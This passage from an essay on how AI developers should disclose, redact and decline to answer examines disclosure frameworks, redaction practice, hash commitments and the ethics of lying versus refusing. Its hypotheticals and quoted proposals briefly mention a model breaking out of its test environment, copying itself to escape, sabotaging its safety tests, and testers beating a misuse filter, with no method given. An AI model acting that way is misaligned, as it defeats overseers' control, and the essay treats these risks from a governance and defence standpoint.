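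Outsiders cannot easily judge whether MIRI's secrecy was worthwhile, because they cannot compare the harm it prevented with the criticism it kept away. If the unpublished work contained nothing dangerous, MIRI gave up two years of outside comment for little benefit. But it announced and explained the policy, and it withheld research results rather than its views about the danger. It also had no product that put the public at risk. Privacy by default may suit an organization searching for basic insights into intelligence, but a developer should publish its safety plan by default and give a reason for each part it withholds.

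### Models that only the company uses

That default is hardest to apply to developers' internal use of models, where outsiders see least. Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, generate training data and run experiments on the next generation of models. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of things to disclose about this work. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for work that shapes its AI research, development or core infrastructure, even if customers can use it for other things.

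The framework has four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk | Ways to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps and see how quickly AI is taking over AI research | Reveals strategy and may make rivals race harder | Publish after a short delay; give summary figures; send the rest to regulators |
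| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; how much of their work experts review | Shows how far an accident could spread | Exposes working methods and attracts criticism | Publish a general summary and give trusted reviewers the details |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Shows whether safeguards work, and helps outsiders find faults | Helps attackers and may embarrass the company | Redact the public version; transfer the full one securely |
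| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems; planned responses to alarming behaviour | Shows who is in control and how far insiders could misuse the models | May discourage the company from looking for its own faults | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

If a company will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items they consider useful and easy to report. The company should say which alarming behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, and what safety measures it applies to the internal models. It should also say what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

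The framework makes it harder for companies to justify withholding information with a general appeal to secrecy. A company that refuses to publish its share of computing power because rivals might react can still publish a rounded figure or give the exact one to a regulator. Most of the risks in the table can be addressed without withholding the information entirely.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep their findings confidential to protect a company's reputation, since companies may then be more open with them. This is plausible, and a frank private review is better than a guarded public one if the company then fixes the fault. But if it doesn't, the public is exposed to a danger that the reviewer knows about and cannot mention. This confidentiality should at least end when a company leaves a serious fault in place.

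Until people know more about the risks of disclosure, Charnock and colleagues would leave companies to decide which details to publish and which to share privately. They admit that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models. They still think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a misleading written report would later count against them. But it would do so only if somebody eventually found out what had happened inside the company.

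### Four degrees of openness

Charnock and colleagues take it for granted that companies will keep most of their technical secrets. The AI Futures Project, which had already argued against training AGI in secret, questions this in its 2026 plan, *AI 2040*. The plan recommends a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development down and check each other's compliance. Each government must be able to verify the deal without trusting the other, and model weights must be safe from even the most capable state hackers. The plan considers four regimes:

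| Regime | What the public sees | What stays inside | Estimated share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experiments, almost immediately | Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both sides approve, possibly with redactions | Most research, at guarded sites with American and Chinese auditors | About 47% |
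| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | The research, along with the researchers and auditors, who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research to see | No new algorithms to protect | None given |

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. Anyone could buy computing time at the research sites and run experiments on the latest models, just as the companies' own staff do. To stop people from smuggling out the models' weights, the sites would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, sending out ten terabytes of weights would take up the whole connection for nearly four months. Everything sent over the connection would also appear in a public database. Some algorithms would stay secret, because part of the progress in AI comes from improvements to large datasets that the sites would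 not publish.

The plan calls for so much openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater threat than covert projects. Secrecy makes covert projects harder, but openness makes good regulation more likely. Under a more secretive regime, a few officials would have to decide which AI systems were safe, and the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies those officials were regulating. With open research, academics, rival companies and members of the public could all check a safety case and look for hidden loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model. Outside reviewers who see only selected material have to know in advance what to ask for, which makes it hard to find a danger that nobody has thought of.

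Openness would also change what companies gain by racing. Suppose a company could build a more capable model by letting it reason in a form people cannot read. If every rival could copy the method at once, the company would give up a valuable safety check for an advantage it could not keep. It would also know that no rival was developing such a method in secret.

The estimated leaks support this case less than they might appear to. Moving from filtered to total transparency would leak about 20 percentage points more of the algorithms, which may seem a small increase for so much scrutiny. But the project calls these numbers very rough guesses and says it has no expertise in security. The percentage also doesn't show how important the leaked algorithms are, and the additional ones might include the one that a covert project needed most.

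A critic could also object that if the most careful companies are also the ones that guard their secrets best, forcing everyone to publish would help reckless companies more than careful ones. The plan acknowledges that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it, and that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad.

The plan's main defence against leaks is a limit on the development of new algorithms, which two governments would enforce. This is the most serious difficulty for a developer today, because without such a deal, a company that published its algorithms would help every competitor and get nothing in return. The plan therefore gives a company acting alone good reason to publish its safety reasoning and evidence, but not all of its code.

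### How to make a redaction defensible

Someone must still decide about individual passages. A reader will have better grounds for trusting a redaction if the company takes four steps:

1. **Name the gap.** Mark the place and describe in general terms what is missing, for example "two paragraphs on how testers beat the filter".
2. **Give the reason.** "The method still works on other companies' models" is specific enough for someone to dispute, while "security" is not.
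3. **Show the full text to someone independent.** This person should be free to say in public whether the reason is good and whether the missing passage would change a reader's conclusion.
4. **Set a date for review.** The date can also be an event, such as the release of a fix.

Naming a gap can create an attention hazard. Where that risk is real, the company can use a vaguer label, such as "a passage on biological safeguards", and leave the independent reader to check the rest.

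Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026 and introduced a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic said it would try to keep redactions to a minimum and listed four reasons for making them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, so the company may also redact for other reasons. Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to tell readers where it had removed something.

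Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had filled that gap by version 3.4, in July. The company now promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public report. It also aims to briefly justify each one, though it warns that many of the justifications will be "very high-level". This meets the first step and part of the second.

Anthropic's rules on outside review partly meet the third. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model whose capabilities cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions remove so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the company's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the redactions have gone that far. The trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors,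 has also been able to request a review since April, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They must say whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report. These are the right questions. The weakness is that when its models fall below the threshold, Anthropic can redact a report heavily without an outside review unless the trust requests one.

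Employees provide another check, though a narrower one than before. In February Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July it promised them to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to other staff with regular clearance. Two hundred people are still enough to make an indefensible redaction risky, if some of them are willing to object.

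Anthropic's rules on publication and review contain nothing like the fourth step. If the company removes a passage about a weakness and fixes the weakness a month later, the rules do not require it to restore the passage. It writes a new report every few months, so it could review the old redactions each time.

### Proving later what a document said

A company that cannot publish a document yet can still prove later that it has not rewritten it. Cryptographers call the method a commitment. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The company would proceed as follows:

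1. Settle the exact text of the document, *m*.
2. Choose a long random number, *r*, and keep it secret.
3. Join the two and compute the hash, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. Publish *c* somewhere the company cannot alter or backdate it, such as a newspaper, with a description of the document and a date for revealing it.
5. On that date, publish *m* and *r*. Anyone can then compute the hash and check that it matches *c*.

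If the company changes even a comma, the hash changes completely. To cheat, it would need to find two texts with the same hash, which for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method, far more than any computer could make. The random number keeps readers from guessing the text. If Brackwater hashed only the sentence "Testers beat our filter 6 times in 100", anyone could hash the same sentence with every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

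A matching hash proves that the text existed when the company published the hash and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is true or complete, or that the company followed it. A dishonest company could publish hashes of ten contradictory plans in different places and later reveal only the plan that turned out best. Numbering all hashes in one public list would make that much harder. The company could also refuse to reveal the document, but everyone would then see that it had broken its promise.

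A commitment also gives the public nothing to judge in the meantime. It would help an inquiry establish what a developer knew before a disaster, but it could not help anyone prevent the disaster, so it is useful alongside an independent reader but a poor substitute for one.

### Announcing a danger without its details

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is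 designed to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics.

The statement gave defenders an action to take without giving attackers usable instructions. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Those attacks affected no system in use, so criminals gained little from the details. Anthropic withheld more in December, which fits the greater potential for harm.

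But the companies acknowledged only some of what they left out. They did not name the affected standards or say why they were withholding the names. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the government hadn't named them either, and that nobody had explained whether the findings weakened the standards or broke them completely. Without these details, people online made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks might be vulnerable within days. Secrecy about the December findings was one cause, but Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading a prediction by Scott Aaronson.

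In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) argues that this kind of panic is harmful because organizations that rush to replace their encryption may disable important systems. He also describes how experts tried to work out the missing names. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the government's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. If he is right, a skilled attacker could have made the same inference while ordinary system owners still had no official confirmation.

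The companies could reply that officially naming the weak standards would have shown every attacker which ones to attack with a powerful AI model, and that the remedy is the same whichever standard is weak. This is a reasonable defence, but the names would have helped organizations decide which systems to replace first. The companies should at least have said that they were withholding the names, and why.

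The two companies also fell short on independent review. The government saw the findings, but its National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian notes that many cryptographers distrust it. He wants outside cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk about what they learn. The companies may not have been free to decide this themselves, since Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down their AI cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at future findings. The companies defended continuing such research by citing the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), who argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that testing cryptography to its limits makes it stronger.

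The joint statement contains no hash of either company's findings. Publishing one would have let others check later what each company knew in December, without helping an attacker. The statement also sets no date for publishing more. The companies warned that laboratories outside America are doing this research too, so others may find the same weaknesses and secrecy may not protect anyone for long. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. That would be a sensible time to reconsider what they are withholding, even if much of the internet has not moved by then.

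## Declining without deceiving

After a developer decides what to withhold, people will keep asking about it, and somebody at the company has to reply. That person can refuse to answer, change the subject, say something true but misleading, or lie. Any of these might keep the secret, but many philosophers think the choice matters a great deal and that a refusal is much easier to justify than a lie.

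### Kant's murderer and Bok's secrets

In a 1796 pamphlet, the French politician and writer Benjamin Constant complained about a "German philosopher" who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who is chasing our friend and asks whether the friend is hiding in our house. Constant told the editor of a German journal that he meant Immanuel Kant, according to Wood's (2012) introduction to *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*. Constant thought such a strict rule would make society impossible. He argued that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

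Kant answered the next year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He argued that even a kind lie wrongs humanity in general, because it makes people's statements less believable and so weakens every right based on a contract. He also thought that liars are responsible for whatever follows from the lie. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowing. The murderer leaves, meets your friend in the street and kills him. Kant thought a court could justly blame you for the death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

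Most people would lie to the murderer despite Kant's argument. But the case he considered is narrower than its reputation suggests. He asked what a person may do who "cannot avoid answering Yes or No", and a company is almost never forced to give a yes or no answer.

Constant's argument works when the lie reaches only the murderer at the door. A false public statement about how testers beat Brackwater's filter would mislead someone planning to make a virus, who has no right to know the method, but it would also mislead customers, journalists and legislators, who have a right to the truth. Brackwater can instead refuse to describe the method, which keeps it from the attacker without deceiving anyone.

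Kant drew the line between refusing and lying more clearly in his letters. Langton's *Maria von Herbert's Challenge to Kant* reproduces his 1792 draft reply to Herbert, an Austrian reader who had lost a man's love by confessing to a long-running lie. Kant told her that we cannot expect complete frankness from people, because everyone fears that others would despise them if they revealed everything. He distinguished a reticent person, who tells the truth but not all of it, from a dishonest person, who says something he knows to be false. He had applied this distinction to himself in a 1766 letter to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, which Mahon (2003) quotes in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*. Kant wrote that he would never have the courage to say many of the things he believed, but "I shall never say anything I do not believe."

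Herbert's next letter shows how easily reticence and dishonesty can be confused. In it, she described her lie as keeping something back to protect the friendship. Whether she had been reticent or dishonest depends on what she let the man believe, which she doesn't explain in her letters.

The American philosopher Sissela Bok gave the contrast its standard modern form. In *Lying* (1978), she defends a strong presumption against lying. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* explains her argument that without a common practice of truth-telling, people could trust nothing they heard or read and would have to find out even the simplest things for themselves. In *Secrets* (1983), she makes no such presumption against secrecy: "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not."

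Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, thinks this view is too lenient about secrets. He defines keeping a secret as withholding something you believe is relevant to the exchange. If you don't mention your inoperable tumour to a stranger on a plane, you are only being reticent, because it has nothing to do with the conversation, but if you hide it from your son, you may be keeping a secret. Mahon argues that every secret needs some justification, because the person keeping it would want to be told if the positions were reversed. But he agrees with Bok that a lie needs a stronger justification.

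A developer that won't discuss its safeguards is keeping a secret in Mahon's sense, because people have asked about them. Bok's view is only slightly more permissive. She presumes, in a passage quoted in Lee's notes on *Bok*, that individuals should have some control over what others learn about their personal lives, but a filter against biological weapons isn't part of anyone's personal life. So on either view, the developer has to give a reason for refusing.

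### Misleading people with the truth

A misleading truth may look like a compromise between refusing and lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the person believe it. Paltering, which is misleading someone with a true statement, falls outside this definition. One of the encyclopedia's examples is Bill Clinton saying "There is no improper relationship", in the present tense, so that people would conclude there had never been one.

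Kant seems to have used this kind of loophole. In 1794 King Friedrich Wilhelm II threatened to punish him for writing about religion. Kant promised "as Your Majesty's loyal subject" to stop lecturing and publishing on it. After the king died, Kant resumed publishing on religion and explained that he had chosen those words so that the promise would expire with the king. *Kant and the King*, by Sorensen and Proops, argues that the phrase did not make the promise expire. If someone says "I guarantee, as your devoted fan, that these guitar strings will not break", the guarantee still holds after the speaker stops being a fan. The paper concludes that Kant made a lying promise. A developer would do much the same if it promised, "as the industry's leader in safety", not to release a dangerous model, and privately planned to drop the promise as soon as a rival took the lead.

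The philosopher Jennifer Saul doubts that choosing misleading words over false ones makes anyone more honest. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday and he was fine, but the doctor knows he has since been killed. The doctor could lie and say "He's fine", or mislead her by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." Many people feel that the second reply is better, although the doctor has the same aim either way and the woman ends up with the same false belief. Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, all else being equal, misleading is no better than lying, except in a few special contexts. The witness box may be one of these, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, Saul's book that includes the doctor example.

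*Better Lie!*, a paper summarized by the Diversity Reading List, argues that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar needs listeners only to believe what they hear, while a misleader also needs them to work out an unstated conclusion. Listeners do this because they trust the speaker to be cooperative, so the misleader abuses more of their trust.

Others defend the traditional ranking. Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that lying and misleading damage a speaker's credibility in different ways. If you know that someone misleads people but never lies, you can still rely on what they literally say. Berstler argues in *What's the Good of Language?* that lying is also unfair, since words keep their meanings only because people generally use them truthfully. A liar takes advantage of that practice without doing their share, while a misleader at least keeps to it.

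Webber is right that misleading people differs from lying to them, but the difference matters less when the public is in danger. Suppose Brackwater mentions only the 500 requests that its filter stopped, and a journalist later learns about the testers who got past it. The journalist can still use the figure of 500, which would be worthless if Brackwater had made it up. But anyone who trusted the filter in the meantime was just as exposed as if the company had lied. In court, a lawyer is there to notice the gap and ask about it. Nobody cross-examines a press release, so a company that publishes a misleading one deserves nearly as much blame as one that lies.

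### When silence deceives

A person can also deceive by saying nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on the traditional definition nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. But silence is sometimes a statement. In a 1987 California case, a court asked prospective jurors to raise their hands if certain questions applied to them. One, Eric Meza, kept his hand down and stayed silent. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury.

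Meza's silence meant something because everyone in the room knew what a raised hand would have meant. A company can create a similar expectation by habit. If Brackwater publishes a biological safety test with every model it releases, and then releases one without a test or an explanation, some customers will assume that the model passed. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose work Mahon discusses, argues that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. So Brackwater would have to announce that it was leaving the test out. It may also have to correct an earlier statement that has become false, because people would otherwise go on believing what it told them.

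The duty to correct an error is much stronger if the developer caused the error, profits from it, or holds a position that calls for correcting it. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte held that anyone who fails to correct another person's error is lying, even if they did nothing to cause it. That rule asks too much, because a developer would have to correct every error it found online.

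In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused many people in AI safety of deceiving the public. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* described people who privately wanted AGI development to stop but thought this politically impossible. These people feared losing influence if they sounded extreme, so in public they asked only for milder measures, while avoiding false statements. Leahy and Alfour argued that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions.

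On the traditional definition this is not lying. The accusation of deception is stronger, but it depends on who is asking and where. An adviser who wants a halt to AGI but doesn't mention it at a dinner party is being reticent. A senator who asks the same adviser what the government should do expects the adviser's real opinion, and will get a false idea of it if the adviser mentions only audits. The adviser could easily avoid this by saying, "I would prefer a halt. I don't think you can pass one, so I am here to ask for audits." The adviser might lose some influence by saying this, as the people Leahy and Alfour criticized feared, but the senator would know what the adviser believes.

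### Neither confirming nor denying

Sometimes refusing to answer gives the secret away. If you say where you were on every night but one, people will wonder about that night. Governments deal with this by refusing to confirm or deny that there is anything to hide.

Lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a Glomar response, after the ship *Glomar Explorer*. In 1974 the CIA used the ship, which the businessman Howard Hughes had supposedly built to mine the seabed, to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency then tried to persuade news organizations not to report the story. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court left open the possibility of this kind of answer but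 ordered the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as it could. The government later admitted the CIA's role.

A Glomar response protects a secret only if the speaker also gives it when there is no secret. Suppose a journalist asks Brackwater every month whether one of its models has broken out of its test environment, and a breakout happens in one month out of ten. Brackwater always refuses to answer after a breakout. In the quiet months it refuses a fraction *q* of the time and otherwise says truthfully that nothing happened. After a refusal, the chance that there was a breakout is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*).

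| Share of quiet months in which Brackwater refuses | Chance of a breakout, given a refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

The journalist will learn nothing from Brackwater's refusals only if the company declines to answer every time. That means withholding good news in nine months out of ten. The temptation to answer is greatest when a false rumour is spreading and the company could end it with one sentence. If it does answer, people will read its next refusal as a confession.

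Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) explains why nobody can use this method for everything. Suppose you hid a fugitive from the police last night, and a friend asks what you were doing. Refusing to say reveals something unless you also refuse after nights when you stayed at home. You would have to do the same for every subject on which you might one day have a secret, and you could then hardly answer any question. Police officers at the door also won't know or care about your policy. Yudkowsky thinks the method works for a few well-understood subjects, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons or whether someone wrote an anonymous book.

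A developer could reasonably use a Glomar response for questions such as where it stores backup copies of a model's weights, or whether it has set traps for intruders on its network. It would be a bad policy for the journalist's question because it would hide every breakout, and the public has a strong claim to know about breakouts. If Brackwater needs to protect the details, it can confirm the breakout and refuse to describe how the model broke out.

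### Saying in advance when one would lie

Yudkowsky would lie to the police to protect a fugitive, so he can't promise never to lie. *Meta-Honesty* instead proposes promising to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to always answer frankly and truthfully when asked in what kinds of situation you would lie. The person asking would have to avoid using such questions to uncover a particular secret.

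Yudkowsky, for example, says he would lie to protect a fugitive but not to hide a secret date. If he had been on a date, he would say that he couldn't tell you where he had been. If you know this and he tells you he stayed at home, you can rule out that he was on a date but not that he was helping a fugitive. He warns that the code is no excuse for ordinary lies. Before each lie, anyone who follows the code must ask whether they would publicly defend that lie as something an unusually honest person ought to do. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, picks out this test as central. Bok had proposed a similar test in *Lying*, asking whether a lie could be justified openly to reasonable people, including those it would deceive.

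A company could publish a list of the subjects on which it will refuse to answer, but it should not reserve the right to lie about any of them. If Brackwater announced that it might lie to the public to protect national security, nobody could believe its denials on that subject again, even when they were true. A person sometimes faces a murderer or a secret policeman who demands an immediate answer, and may see no alternative to lying, but a company usually has time to write that it won't discuss the subject.

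In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*, published in December 2019, the writer Zack M. Davis criticized Yudkowsky's emphasis on literal truth. Yudkowsky had praised the habit of asking whether each sentence one says is literally true. Davis replied that ordinary language is too flexible for this to rule out much. A study group can say it has come a long way today without having left the room, and everyone understands. The same flexibility lets a clever speaker find true sentences that support almost any false impression. Brackwater could say "No outside tester has beaten our filter this quarter" when it has not hired any. That sentence would pass a check for literal truth, so whoever checks it also has to ask what the listener will conclude from it.

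Yudkowsky himself answers far more questions than his code requires. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large AI training runs, to be enforced if necessary by an airstrike on a rogue data centre. People responded with extreme hypothetical questions about what he would accept to prevent extinction, and quoted his answers to make him look like a fanatic. He kept answering, and joked that he would immediately lose all his "magic powers" if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly.

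His critics learned exactly what he believed, but his bluntest answers drew attention away from his argument. A writer could ignore most such hypothetical questions without wronging anyone, since people often ask them only to get an embarrassing quotation. Developers have less excuse when the answer is part of their safety plan, as it is for "What would you do if you caught your best model sabotaging its safety tests a week before release?" A developer has good reason to refuse only when the question is detailed enough that answering would help an attacker, such as whether the developer would notice someone copying its weights in a particular way.

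### What listeners notice and resent

An evasion would be no worse than a clumsy refusal if listeners always noticed it. Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested whether they do in four experiments, reported in *The Artful Dodger* (2011). In the basic design, all viewers watched a speaker in a mock political debate give the same answer about health care, but some heard a question about health care, others about illegal drug use and others about terrorism. Viewers tended to notice the evasion when the question was about terrorism. When it was about drugs, they often missed the evasion and did not think worse of the speaker for it.

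Rogers and Norton think this happens because listeners are mostly deciding whether they like the speaker, and pay little attention to whether the answer fits the question. Viewers also liked a speaker who smoothly answered a similar question more than one who hesitantly answered the question asked. They caught more dodges when the researchers told them to look out for relevance, or kept the question on screen during the answer. People may listen more closely to an interview about mass death than to a mock debate, but a broadcaster or company could still easily keep the question on screen.

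*Artful Paltering* (2017), by Rogers and four colleagues, reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, or misleading people with true statements, in negotiations. In one pilot study, more than half of the business executives admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations. Palterers tended to get better deals than people who told the truth, but they were more likely to end up without any deal, and their reputations suffered when the other side found out. The palterers pointed out that everything they had said was true, but the people they misled cared about the false impression. Those people judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question, which is how a developer would usually use it.

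A paper quoted in *Meta-Honesty* found a similar split over silence. In seven experiments with 3,883 people, speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, but listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers focused on the rule they would break, while listeners focused on whether the deception helped or hurt them. The experiments concerned lies meant to benefit the listener, and a company that hides a faulty filter is mostly helping itself, so the results don't mean that the public would like developers to lie. But they do suggest that a company can strictly follow its own honesty rules and still leave people feeling cheated.

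Openly refusing to answer has drawbacks too. In *The Economic and Interpersonal Consequences of Deflecting Direct Questions* (2020), Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer compared ways of handling a question that would be expensive to answer honestly, such as whether a job candidate has other offers. People who answered truthfully lost money. Those who lied could do well but risked their reputation if anyone found out. Those who openly declined kept the information to themselves, but the other side liked and trusted them less. Those who deflected by asking a question of their own also kept the information to themselves, and did less harm to the other side's opinion of them.

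Deflecting questions is useful advice for somebody selling a car. An AI developer that follows it is evading, because deflection works best when the questioner forgets that the original question is still open. The public will often like a company better for evading than for honestly declining to answer, so companies have a standing incentive to evade. Interviewers can reduce that incentive by repeating the question.

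### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

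Altman talked about jobs and did not mention extinction. He expected AI to affect jobs significantly, in ways that would be hard to predict, and believed there would be better jobs in the end. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, said a little later that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the field would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

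Altman's first reply looks like the dodge that Rogers and Norton studied, but Blumenthal had asked two questions at once and supplied an easy answer to the harder one. Altman may have dodged on purpose or just taken the answer he was offered. Either way, another witness had to bring the hearing back to the question.

Altman's second reply was true but vague. "Significant harm to the world" could describe a recession, which is far from the "lights out for all of us" he had warned of earlier that year. Some critics called this a lie of omission, since people who swear to tell the whole truth raise the kind of expectation that Carson described. In Altman's defence, Blumenthal had just read out the frightening sentence, so Altman could hardly hide that he had written it. Mahon would call this non-acknowledgment, which means leaving unsaid something that both people already know, and he sees nothing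 wrong with it in itself. This defence works only if the senators understood that Altman still meant what he had written, and Blumenthal, at least, might not have, given his suggestion about jobs.

Altman was more forthcoming later in the hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might intentionally or unintentionally use it to kill everyone, and to say what reforms they would make. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke the licences, safety standards that included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Two weeks later he signed the public statement on the risk of extinction, so he did not hide the danger from the public for long. But the senator who had asked him directly for his worst fear never got a plain answer at the hearing. Altman could have answered briefly,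 "That AI kills everyone, though I think we can prevent it."

### What Sutskever would not discuss

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, openly declined to answer a question in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. After they discussed why people learn to generalize from far fewer examples than AI models need, Patel asked how researchers might train models to learn more as people do. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions on this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them".

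He did say that he thought it could be done, since people are proof that such learning is possible. One obstacle, he said, might be that human neurons do more computation than scientists think. He believed that some principle of machine learning was involved, but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. Patel joked that nobody listened to the podcast, but got no more details.

Listeners could tell exactly where Sutskever's answer stopped, which they could not do with Altman's first reply. Sutskever also had a better reason to decline. Patel had asked how to make models more capable, and the answer might help rivals build dangerous systems without telling the public anything about safety. If Patel had asked how Safe Superintelligence would prevent a catastrophe, the same reply would have been much harder to defend.

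The reason Sutskever gave was weak, though. "Circumstances" might mean competition, danger or a promise to investors, and listeners might accept one of these but not another. A refusal can also serve as advertising, because someone who declines to reveal a valuable idea implies that they have one, and nobody outside the company can check. Sutskever probably does have ideas worth protecting, given his record in the field, but a less scrupulous executive with no such ideas could use the same words to deceive investors.

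### How to refuse honestly

These cases and experiments suggest a procedure for a developer that has a good reason not to answer:

1. Repeat the question, or print it above the reply, so that everyone can see whether the answer fits. If the questioner has suggested an easier question, answer the harder one first.
2. Answer as much as you safely can, including the parts that look bad.
3. Say plainly which part you are refusing. Say "we won't" unless somebody really has forbidden you to speak, because "we can't" is otherwise a lie. So is "we don't know" when you do.
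4. Give the real reason. If you have two, such as security and embarrassment, admit both.
5. If even a refusal would reveal the secret, say that you never confirm or deny anything on this subject. Do this only if you have kept to that policy when the truth was harmless, and will go on doing so.
6. Before you publish, ask someone outside the company what they would conclude from the reply. If they would conclude something false, rewrite it.
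7. As with a redaction, say who has seen the missing part and when you will reconsider. Correct the reply if it stops being true.

Brackwater's reply to the journalist might then read: "You asked how we will keep our model from helping a mass murderer. We can't yet do it reliably. Our filter stopped all 500 requests in the standard test, but testers we hired got past it 6 times in 100. We will not release the model until we have fixed this. We won't say how they did it, because the method may work on other companies' models. We have given the details to government testers, and we will reconsider publishing them when we have a fix." An attacker learns from this that the filter has a weakness, which any attacker would have assumed. The journalist can report how often the filter failed, what the company will do about it, and what it refused to say.

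## What a refusal tells the listener

A developer can refuse honestly and still leave the listener guessing why. If Brackwater says only that it will not discuss its safeguards against biological misuse, it may be protecting good safeguards or hiding the lack of them. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. Their best-known result is that if the seller stays silent about the product's quality, the buyer should assume it is as bad as it could be.

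### Why silence could mean the worst

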